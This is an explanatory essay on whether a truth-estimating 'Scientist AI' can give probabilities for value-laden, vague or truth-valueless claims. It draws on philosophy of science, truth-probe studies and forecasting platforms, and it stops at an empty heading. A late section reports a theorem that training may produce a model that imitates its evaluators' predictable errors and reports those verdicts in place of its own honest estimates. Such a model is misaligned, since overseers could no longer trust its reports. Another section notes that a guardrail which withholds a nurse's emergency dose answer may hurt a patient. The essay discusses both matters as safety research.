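Two systems could agree on all the facts and still assign the same claim probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. Even judging by income alone requires a choice between using the average change and looking at how most workers fared. If 60% of the workers lost 1% of their income and the other 40% gained 6.5%, the average change is a gain of 2%, although most workers lost money.

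Real findings can depend on the measure too. Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. In 2023, Kahneman and two colleagues revised the finding about emotional well-being, reporting that happiness kept rising with income for most people. Better evidence brought the results for the two measures closer together, but it couldn't show which was the right measure of a good life.

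### Putting the definition in the question

The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested keeping value judgements out of science by distinguishing between appraising something, or judging it by an ideal you endorse, and estimating how far it has the features the ideal describes. Alexandrova turns this into a method for rewriting mixed claims as conditionals, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, the policy reduced well-being". Someone can assert this without believing that well-being is life satisfaction. A truth-estimating AI could do the same by putting the definition in the context of the query, much as it could answer separately for each published definition of democracy.

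Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definitions. Other traditions have defined well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state, and researchers can't study every definition. This matters less for a system that answers questions on request, because users can supply their own definitions. But most users won't, so the system still needs default definitions.

Her second objection is harder to avoid. Definitions of thick terms often contain other thick terms, which bring in further value judgements. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must also define "authentic", and definitions of child well-being mention "healthy" parental involvement. She also thinks that scientists learn about values by studying facts. For example, developmental psychologists concluded that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what institutional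 care did to orphans. If scientists had to leave all value judgements to others, this knowledge would go unused.

Alexandrova would therefore keep mixed claims in science and regulate them with three rules. Researchers should state their value assumptions, check whether a finding holds under rival definitions, and, if it doesn't, consult the people the finding affects. The UK's Office for National Statistics did something similar between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what a national measure of well-being should include. The warehouse finding doesn't hold under rival definitions, so under her rules the workers should have a say in which measure the economists use.

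### Can a description replace "cruel"?

Rewriting a mixed claim as a purely factual one works only if the factual part of a thick term such as "cruel" can be separated from the evaluation. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought it could. On his view, "cruel" has a descriptive meaning, perhaps "deliberately causing severe suffering", and people normally also use the word to condemn. A bullfighting enthusiast could agree that bullfighting fits that description without condemning it. If Hare is right, a truth-estimating AI could estimate the probability that the description applies and leave the user to decide whether to condemn the act.

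John McDowell disagreed, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the disentangling argument. He doubted that someone who didn't understand the concern behind a thick term could work out how to apply it to new cases, because the things it covers may have nothing else in common. Hilary Putnam gave two examples involving cruelty. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't usually cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person into wasting their gifts may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Defining cruelty as "deliberately causing severe suffering" therefore misclassifies both cases. "Causing serious harm without good reason" might be a better definition, but "harm" and "good reason" are evaluative terms too.

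Bernard Williams, who introduced the terms "thick" and "thin", stressed that many thick concepts belong to a particular way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "chaste", which has a role only within a certain kind of sexual morality. Williams thought that people who live by such a morality can know that someone is chaste. An outsider who rejects it may not want to call that person chaste or unchaste. Assigning a probability to "she is chaste" therefore presupposes a concept that the user may reject.

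Putnam's examples show that short definitions of "cruel" fail. They don't prove that a much longer description would fail too, though nobody seems to have produced one that works. If McDowell is right, a factual rewrite will misclassify some cases however carefully someone writes it. A Predictor might still learn to apply "cruel" as people do, by modelling the concerns behind the word. But the probability it assigned would then depend on whose concerns it had learned.

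Users can often ask their question without the thick term. A prison inspector who asks whether guards withheld water for more than twelve hours can get a useful probability without defining cruelty. A judge has less freedom to avoid the term, because the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" and the judge has to decide what that covers.

### Rudner on the cost of a mistake

"This batch of vaccine contains no live polio virus" contains no thick terms. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values affect how scientists treat even claims like this:

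1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So to accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We should demand much stronger evidence for the hypothesis about the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

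Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a hypothesis doesn't come with a single cost of error. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis about the virus is the same in both cases. Suppose that using a clean batch gains one unit of value and using a contaminated batch loses L units. If p is the probability that the batch is clean, using it is worthwhile when p is greater than L(1 − p), which means

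p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 0.98 if L is 49 for monkeys, and 0.9999 if L is 9,999 for children. A batch with a 0.99 probability of being clean is therefore good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so it makes little sense to ask whether a scientist should simply "accept" that it is clean. The problem is worse for a law of physics, because people rely on it in many decisions with different stakes.

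Jeffrey therefore rejects premise 1. He suggests that the scientist's job is to assign probabilities, which other people can combine with their own values when they decide what to do. He presents this as the conclusion Rudner's argument leads to once we drop the assumption that scientists accept hypotheses, not as a fully satisfactory account of science.

A truth-estimating AI is an attempt to build Jeffrey's scientist. A vet and a paediatrician could both use its 0.99, but only if nobody has already included the cost of a mistake in the number. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a classifier has a preference if its designers artificially give one class double weight. Suppose the real probability of contamination is 0.3, and training penalises errors on contaminated batches twice as heavily as errors on clean ones. The report with the lowest expected penalty is then

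(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.46.

The vet would mistake 0.46 for a probability. If she then applied her own safety margin, she would count the harm of contamination twice.

### Is reporting a probability also a value judgement?

Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the first has probability p. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does reporting probabilities.

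As it stands, this argument leads to an infinite regress. To accept "The probability is 0.99", the scientist would need that claim to be probable enough, which would require assigning it a probability, and so on. People can also be 0.99 confident of something without accepting any hypothesis about their confidence.

But publishing a probability does involve decisions. Nobody can compute the Scientist AI's ideal posterior exactly, so its developers have to decide when an approximation is good enough. If the system estimates a risk at 0.04, with a possible error of 0.02, and the limit is 0.05, somebody has to decide whether to treat the risk as below the limit. Bengio and colleagues recommend wider margins when safety is at stake, which is sensible and also follows from Rudner's premise 4.

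Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion. Part of the defence concerns the form scientists' advice has to take. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist who puts the probability somewhere between 85% and 93% has to choose a label, and the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Steele also distinguishes private decisions from public ones. Forming an opinion about the climate may not affect anyone else, but putting it in a report for ministers does.

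The philosopher Gregor Betz replied that scientists can avoid such judgements by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. The scientist could say "between 80% and 95%" and let the ministers decide what to do. This works in some cases, but very wide ranges aren't much use, and someone still has to decide which doubts are reasonable.

Eric Winsberg's work on climate models challenges Jeffrey more directly. Modellers have spent decades choosing which processes to represent first and which predictions to improve, based partly on what people cared about. He argues that these priorities affect the probabilities the models produce, and that nobody can now separate out their influence. Scientists could make a forecast less certain to account for a neglected process, but they may not know by how much, because they estimate that uncertainty partly with the same models.

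This doesn't mean that scientists may believe whatever they would like to be true. Even Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, doesn't allow values to count as evidence. Alexandrova explains that, in Douglas's view, values can properly guide the choice of topic and method, but once the evidence is in, their only role is to help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

Premise 4 seems right whenever somebody accepts a hypothesis. Premise 1 is too strong because, as Jeffrey's reply suggests, the Scientist AI can estimate the probability that a batch is clean without accepting or rejecting anything. But that reply doesn't work for the system's training records, which the design does accept, since it gives every factual observation a probability of 1. If one in a thousand laboratory results contains a recording error, entering "Batch 12 tested negative" as a fact ignores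 that possibility. This may be fine if the batch is meant for monkeys, but not if it is meant for children.

### How values get into the number

Values can affect a probability long before the system calculates it, and the user can't see them in the output.

Values can enter a factual claim through the definition of a term. Whether child poverty in the United States rose between 2021 and 2022 depends on how poverty is defined. It fell from 15.3% to 15.0% on the Census Bureau's official measure, but more than doubled, from 5.2% to 12.4%, on its supplemental measure. The supplemental measure counts tax credits and non-cash benefits, and a temporary expansion of the child tax credit had ended. If a system uses the official measure by default, its answer depends on a value judgment about whether this help should count when deciding who is poor.

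Labels in a dataset can also depend on value judgments. A 2000 paper by Douglas describes a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks unnecessary regulation, and not counting it risks missing a cause of cancer. If the dataset contains only the final count, recorded as a measurement, the Predictor can't learn that anyone made this choice.

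The choice of sources can matter just as much. A 2008 review compared published trials of antidepressants with the files of the US drug regulator. About 94% of the published trials appeared to have positive results, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all the registered trials positive. Using only peer-reviewed articles would make the drugs look better than they are, even though the rule sounds neutral. The prior raises a similar problem. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely if a solvent causes cancer as if it doesn't. A prior of 0.01 then leads to a probability of 0.17, and a prior of 0.10 leads to 0.69. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument doesn't cover a prior or dataset engineered to steer the system towards harm.

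Finally, values can influence which questions get asked. In Alexandrova's example, researchers who see divorce only as a loss tend to measure shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while those who also see it as a chance to change will ask how people are coping years later. A system asked only the first kind of question could answer every one correctly and still give a misleading picture of divorce. The Scientist AI's developers also choose questions for training, because the design requires a minimum share of the training queries to concern the harm that the system is meant to prevent. This requirement shouldn't change the ideal answers, but it affects which answers become accurate first.

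### "Will this action cause harm?"

Fornasiere and colleagues want the guardrail to answer questions such as "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" "Harm" is a thick term, so any answer is a mixed claim. Bengio and colleagues don't define harm themselves. They say that choosing the harmful event, H, is a normative decision that people should make. For whatever event the designers specify, their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor that would make the event much more likely, even with the guardrail in place.

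In one example, H is that the system has "meaningfully" reduced people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, so the designers have to decide what counts as meaningful. In another, H is that the system has caused resources to become concentrated in a single actor beyond some threshold, which the designers have to set. In a third, H is that the system has caused severe mental-health harm to N users who were healthy at first, so the designers have to choose N and decide what counts as severe.

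Bengio and colleagues think that defining H well enough to withstand an AI optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say H doesn't have to be perfect here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is some reassurance about the Predictor, which neither pursues nor avoids H, but less so for anyone who suffers a harm the designers left out, because the guardrail won't check for it.

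#### Two thresholds

Bengio and colleagues use α for the guardrail's limit on how far one answer may raise the log-odds of H. This limit could block an accurate forecast of a bank run. Changes in log-odds reflect proportional changes in the odds, so the guardrail can withhold an answer that adds a little risk and release one that adds much more. Suppose α is 0.1. An answer that raises the risk of H from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 10% to 10.9% adds just under 0.1, so the guardrail releases it, even though it adds 90 times as much risk. People could reasonably prefer either a proportional or an absolute limit, but they should know which one they have chosen.

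Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the risk of H starts at 0.001, and the system releases 50 answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds. Each answer meets the threshold α, but if the effects accumulate, the risk rises to about 0.08. Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use, and call it normative too. They stress that meeting α on each answer doesn't guarantee meeting A_safe, so developers have to check or assume this separately. Lowering A_safe permits less risk but also puts more Predictors in the "dangerous" category, which can weaken the theorem's guarantee.

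#### Several readings of "harm"

The designers can describe H in ordinary language, and the Predictor can then spread its probability over several readings of that description. Suppose an AI assistant is about to email a whole company to say which illness is keeping a colleague away. On a narrow reading, harm means physical injury, and the risk is 0.01 whether or not the assistant sends the email. On a broad reading, harm includes distress and loss of privacy, and sending the email raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.60.

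| Weight on the broad reading | Risk if the assistant sends the email | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.246 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 1.4 |

If α is 1, the guardrail blocks the email in both cases. A reading with a weight of only 0.05 can therefore be enough to stop an action, which is the cautious behaviour Bengio and colleagues want. If α is 2, the guardrail blocks the email only in the first case. The colleague's privacy is then protected only if the broad reading has enough weight, and the system may have learned that weight from how often people use "harm" in that sense.

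Also, blocking is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume this and say that other cases need separate analysis. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug in an emergency, withholding the answer could hurt the patient. The designers then have to weigh the harm of withholding an answer against the harm of giving it, since reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other.

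### US rules on truth and neutrality

The US government has tried to separate facts from values in the AI systems it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order doesn't directly regulate models that companies sell to the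 public.

Some of the order's examples are easy to classify. One AI model it criticises made a factual error when it changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Another made a moral judgement when it told users not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Mixed claims are harder to assess. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with an ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion. But researchers have tested whether employers are less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names by sending out fictitious applications. Whether a difference in contact rates amounts to systemic racism depends partly on the definition. A model could report the rates under the first principle. To answer yes or no when a user asks whether hiring is systemically racist, however, it would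 have to adopt a definition that one side may regard as ideological.

A model can comply with the ban by giving its definition along with its answer, because the ban exempts judgements that users can readily see. This is close to Alexandrova's first rule. But the ban covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally, and one of her two main worries is that researchers fail to notice their own value judgements. A developer who uses the official poverty measure out of habit hasn't intentionally encoded a judgement, but users who ask about child poverty in 2022 will still get the answer that it barely changed.

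## What language models do with statements that lack a clear truth value

The Scientist AI is not yet a working product, so most of the evidence about how an AI handles statements without a clear truth value comes from ordinary language models. Researchers can ask such a model whether a statement is true, or they can look for a sign of truth or falsehood in its internal activity, which might be more reliable than its answers.

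### How a truth probe works

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, and it revises these lists in a series of layers. Researchers call the lists activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation from one layer and returns a label. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, train truth probes in roughly three steps:

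1. They collect short statements with known truth values, on subjects such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activation at its end, in a layer where true and false statements are far apart compared with the spread within each group.
3. They fit a classifier to the activations and labels, then test it on other statements.

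One simple classifier takes the average activation of true statements and subtracts the average activation of false ones to get a direction, w. A new statement with activation h gets the score s = w·h + b, where b sets the boundary, and a positive score means "true". The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

The pattern could come from the probe instead of the model. To check, Bao and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They measured how often a probe gave a random true statement a higher score than a random false one (the AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. On statements about animals, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights, so the model's training produced the difference.

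A two-way probe puts every input on one side of its boundary, even "Hello!". If the activation for "Hello!" lies well inside the "true" side, the probe might return 0.8. A result of 0.5 would not be much more informative. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that it could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate the cases. They also warn that scaling a score to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

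### What happens when someone adds "not"

A probe that tracks truth should give the opposite classification when a statement is negated. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers conclude that weaker models represent truth less consistently, though they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

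How well a probe works also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0. Their performance on negated statements recovered in the middle layers.

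A formula from Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) helps to explain the reversal. It treats the activation of a statement as approximately

μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The difference between true and false is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe that learned its direction from affirmative statements will see a gap between true and false negated statements proportional to

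(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the labels are reversed. We would expect this if the early layers associated "Paris" with "France" but had not yet processed the "not".

Training on both affirmative and negated statements allows the probe to isolate t_G. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B and got an AUROC of 1.0 on each kind separately.

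Probes might also succeed by picking up patterns in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with a classifier that uses only the words. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested on a different subject, Spanish translations. The word classifier scored 0.49, which is about chance, while the probes scored 0.97 on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, so wording can't explain that result. But the probes did much worse when they were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one.

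All of these statements are clearly true or clearly false. The experiments show that some models contain a usable signal for them, but do not show how that signal behaves for statements that have no truth value.

### A third label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither", to "true" and "false". They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The more than 22,000 test statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and about half contained "not".

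The researchers built the "neither" statements from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". For the cities, a program learned which letter sequences are common in real city names and generated 500 new names. The researchers removed any that appeared in a geographical database or closely matched a city in a web search, which left 219.

The method trains three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. A formula then converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method also uses every word of a statement instead of only the end, and learns which words carry the signal. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia". Finally, conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled statements to select which labels to keep for a new statement, so that the kept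 labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. If no label or more than one is kept, the method gives no answer.

The table gives the average results without abstention, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

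A two-way probe that could abstain did much worse, scoring between 0.36 and 0.42 on word meanings, depending on the model. If it had been tracking truth, it should not have been confident about the invented statements, but it often labelled them true or false with high confidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since only the three-way probe was trained on invented names. The result still shows that a two-way probe's confidence is poor evidence that a statement has a truth value.

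### What "neither" means here

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement "neither" if the model's knowledge gives too little support both to it and to its negation. If the threshold for enough support is 0.9, "This coin landed heads" counts as "neither" for a model that gives it 0.5, even though the coin has landed one way or the other. The label therefore describes the model's information, not whether the statement has a truth value.

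Philosophers disagree about whether statements about invented cities have truth values. Under Bertrand Russell's theory, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is false because there is no such city. P. F. Strawson would have said that it is neither true nor false. If Staakess were a real village that never appeared in the training data, the statement would be either true or false, but the model would know no more about it and the probe would presumably return the same label. A truth-estimating AI that knew only that the village was in one of about 200 countries could reasonably give each country a probability of around 0.005 instead of using a third truth value.

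Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the invented names as substitutes for things a model could not have learned, and say that researchers still need to check whether these names represent ambiguous or context-dependent statements well. The probe may have learned something simpler, such as how a model reacts to an unfamiliar name. Its successful transfer from cities to medicines doesn't rule this out, because the invented statements in all three datasets contain unfamiliar names.

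One of their examples suggests that the difference matters. They ran the probes on a sentence that makes no factual claim. The two-way probe gave confident scores to some of its words, while the "neither" classifier did not label any of them. That result is reasonable if the classifier detects missing knowledge, but it should have responded if it detects missing truth values. One sentence is weak evidence, and a better test would use familiar words and known facts, as in "A man of 183 cm is tall" or "Red is the best color", so that neither strange names nor missing information could explain the result.

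### Vague words

Direct measurements of how language models treat borderline cases are hard to find. The closest is *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), which examined how Anthropic's Claude Haiku turns words like "slightly" and "somewhat" into numbers when following instructions. The model distinguished weak words from strong ones but lost many finer distinctions. When the prompt included the current settings, they affected the number more than the word did. Near the limits of what was possible, the model switched between acting, hedging and declining to act. Making its output more random spread the numbers out but didn't produce a smooth scale.

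This result comes from one model on one kind of task, without a human comparison, and choosing how far to turn something up differs from judging whether a statement is true. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about taking the weights for "tall" from a language model. The answer should depend somewhat on context, since a man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. But if it depends mostly on what else is in the prompt, two users who mean the same thing by "tall" could get different probabilities for the same man.

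A more direct experiment would be to give a model a series of exact heights and ask for its probability that a man of each height is tall, that he is not tall, and that he is both tall and not tall. The last probability would help show whether the model treats "tall" as a matter of degree or as having a hidden threshold, though the model might only be reproducing how people talk.

### Moral and political questions

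For moral questions, researchers have mostly measured models' choices and opinions, not the probabilities they assign to moral claims being true. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Nino Scherrer and colleagues presented 28 models with 687 scenarios that had a fairly obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 that did not, such as whether to tell a white lie. They estimated how likely each model was to choose each of two actions across several wordings of the question. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some models had clear preferences in ambiguous cases, and some looked uncertain in clear cases only because their choice changed with the wording.

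That last result shows why an average can mislead. A model averages 0.5 if it chooses an action half the time under every wording, but also if it always chooses the action under half of the wordings and never under the others. In the second case, the model's choice depends on the phrasing. Phrasing can also affect answers about plain facts. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked their 16 models directly whether statements were correct, replacing "correct" with "true" or reordering the options sometimes changed the scores considerably.

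Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang tested whether models' answers change when questions are reworded or translated in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were fairly consistent, but less so on controversial topics like euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones like Thanksgiving. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

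The consistency of a model's answers doesn't show whether a question has a factual answer. A model can answer consistently because its sources share an opinion, and Bao and colleagues' probes gave inconsistent results for negated statements about chemical elements, even though those statements clearly have truth values.

### Why correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty

If a model's answers to unclear questions are unreliable, developers might try to train it to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a limit on how far this can work.

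Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of whatever the question asks about, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable, given what it has observed. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and he repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. The definition of honesty covers single answers, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.05 is honest in saying that it won't rain. Friedl and colleagues say the definition would need adapting for a system that reports its probabilities.

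Developers can only reward what they can check. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A system could get a perfect score either by judging the code or by predicting the engineer's labels, as in the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described. The two methods would give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain none.

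The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favour one fully capable system over another, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. A companion theorem covers evaluators who, during training, make mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Every fully capable system is then dishonest, because an honest one would lose points. If the engineer predictably approves 10 faulty pieces of code among the 1,000, an honest system that recognises the faults scores 990, and one that imitates the engineer scores 1,000.

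The main theorem shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how often it will. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour some capable systems over others, for instance by examining their internal activity or preferring simpler explanations. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues could reply that their training isn't indifferent between capable systems, because only one set of answers minimises its objective. But they still rely partly on a preference for short descriptions to give each variable its intended meaning, and the theorem shows how much depends on that preference.

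### Statements that nobody can label

The theorem applies fully to "Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday", which is presumably true or false but which nobody will ever check. A system could answer every checkable question correctly and still handle this statement either by estimating whether he sneezed or by predicting what historians would say.

Friedl and colleagues' approach applies less well to statements without a truth value, because they assume that every question refers to a variable that has a value, and that the developers and the system have the same variables in mind. They acknowledge that this leaves out hard cases, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world.

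If non-cognitivists are right and "Torture is wrong" has no truth value in the sense that the Scientist AI requires, there is no truthful answer for training to reward. Evaluators can still label the sentence "true", and a system can learn to predict that label. With the code, honest reporting and imitation were both possible, and the training didn't favour either. Here, only imitation is certainly possible, and more careful labelling would just make it more accurate.

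### The tests proposed for the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who builds a Scientist AI should test their assumptions about meaning. They suggest several checks:

- Users should get the same probability for a claim after paraphrasing or translating it.
- The probabilities of contradictory claims, and of claims that follow from one another, should fit together.
- The system should separate a claim from a report of it, such as "The Earth is flat" from "The Flat Earth Society said that the Earth is flat".
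- It should still do this in subjects where the training data contain mostly reports.
- The statements that the Explainer proposes should make sense to a person who inspects them.

They present these as tests for a future implementation and give no results. They also suggest an interim experiment, further training an existing language model with the Scientist AI's objective and data, which could show whether the approach improves accuracy. The studies of negation come closest to the second check, but they tested ordinary models, whose training never separated claims from reports.

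Unclear statements make some of these checks hard to score. A contradiction test that expects the probabilities of "That man is tall" and "That man is not tall" to add up to 1 would fail a system that followed Hartry Field's approach to vagueness. Testers could exempt vague statements, but they would first have to decide which statements are vague. Similarly, when comparing claims with reports, testers can score an answer about who said "Torture is wrong", but they have no agreed answer for scoring whether torture is wrong.

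## Forms an answer can take when a statement is not determinate

A tester who asks a truth-estimating AI whether a man of 183 cm is tall has no agreed answer to compare its output with. A user who asks the same question still expects a reply. Apart from returning a single probability and hoping that it means something, the system could do any of the following:

- report who says so, as in "Most people surveyed call a man of 183 cm tall"
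- replace the statement with one that a resolution rule can settle
- give a separate probability for each definition or moral standard
- give a lower and an upper probability
- decline, on the grounds that the question has no true answer.

Forecasting platforms have relied on resolution rules for years, so there is a practical record of how well those work.

### A rule for rain in Montreal

Even "It rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030" needs a rule before anyone can score a forecast of it, because it doesn't specify where in Montreal the rain must fall, how much must fall, or when the day begins. A platform might count the statement as true if the weather station at Montréal–Trudeau airport records at least 0.2 mm of rain from midnight to midnight, Eastern Standard Time. The airport is in Dorval, a separate municipality, so the station might miss a shower downtown. A drizzle of 0.1 mm wouldn't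 count. Rain at 8 p.m. on 31 December wouldn't count either, though it would if the rule used Universal Time, where it is already 1 January. The platform also has to decide whether freezing rain counts and what happens if the station breaks down.

Let S be the original statement and R the statement that the rule's condition is met. Then

P(S) − P(R) = P(S and not R) − P(R and not S).

The two probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the chance that S and R have different truth values. If P(S) is 0.05, the chance of rain that the rule misses is 0.02, and the chance that the rule counts something it shouldn't is 0.005, then P(R) is 0.035. Most users won't mind the difference, but whoever chose 0.2 mm decided that drizzle doesn't matter, and someone planning an outdoor wedding might disagree.

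This check works because S is already close to determinate. If S has no truth value, there is no fact about how often the rule gets S wrong.

### How platforms write, settle and annul questions

On Polymarket, a large prediction market, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) explains that each market has a written rule for what counts as the event, and often lists sources that can settle it. Afterwards someone proposes an outcome to UMA, a blockchain protocol, and puts down a bond. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), others have between two hours and two days to object. If anyone does, the holders of UMA's token vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote "incorrectly" lose tokens. In practice the vote determines which answer is correct, so a holder who isn't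 sure what a word means has a reason to guess how the others will vote.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that disputes were rare, affecting 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025, or about 0.4%, though traders had staked some $972 million on the disputed events. Language models could hardly predict from the rules which events would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues infer that the clarity of the wording doesn't play a decisive role. Disputes may arise more because a word that seems clear, such as "suit", becomes ambiguous when someone wears an unusual jacket.

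Once a dispute had begun, the best model agreed with the token holders' final decision in about 90% of 259 cases. This is evidence that models can predict the vote, which isn't quite the same as determining what happened.

Platforms can also annul a question, so that nobody's forecast counts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate at about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. In their automated alternative, language-model agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts and added resolution criteria, and other agents threw out any that they didn't rate "great" for both quality and clarity. Further filtering left 1,499 questions. A human forecaster checked 100 of these and judged that three needed annulling. From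 this check, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%.

The problem in all three cases was missing data, for instance because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. None was caused by vague wording, presumably because the filter had removed most vaguely worded questions. The three copies of Gemini 3 Pro that did most of the work of settling the questions would also have annulled none of the 1,499, and a fourth agent, using a different model, annulled five. Such low counts are a bad sign for a system that is supposed to detect questions with no answer.

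Annulling a question is like refunding a bet, so a forecast on a question that might be annulled is conditional on the question not being annulled. Suppose a shutdown has a probability of 0.2 and would annul a question about whether unemployment will pass 5%. If unemployment passes 5% with probability 0.5 when there is a shutdown and 0.2 when there isn't, the right forecast for the question is 0.2, but the overall probability that unemployment passes 5% is 0.26.

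Some questions fail because the answer format cannot record what happened. In the 2024 world blitz chess championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

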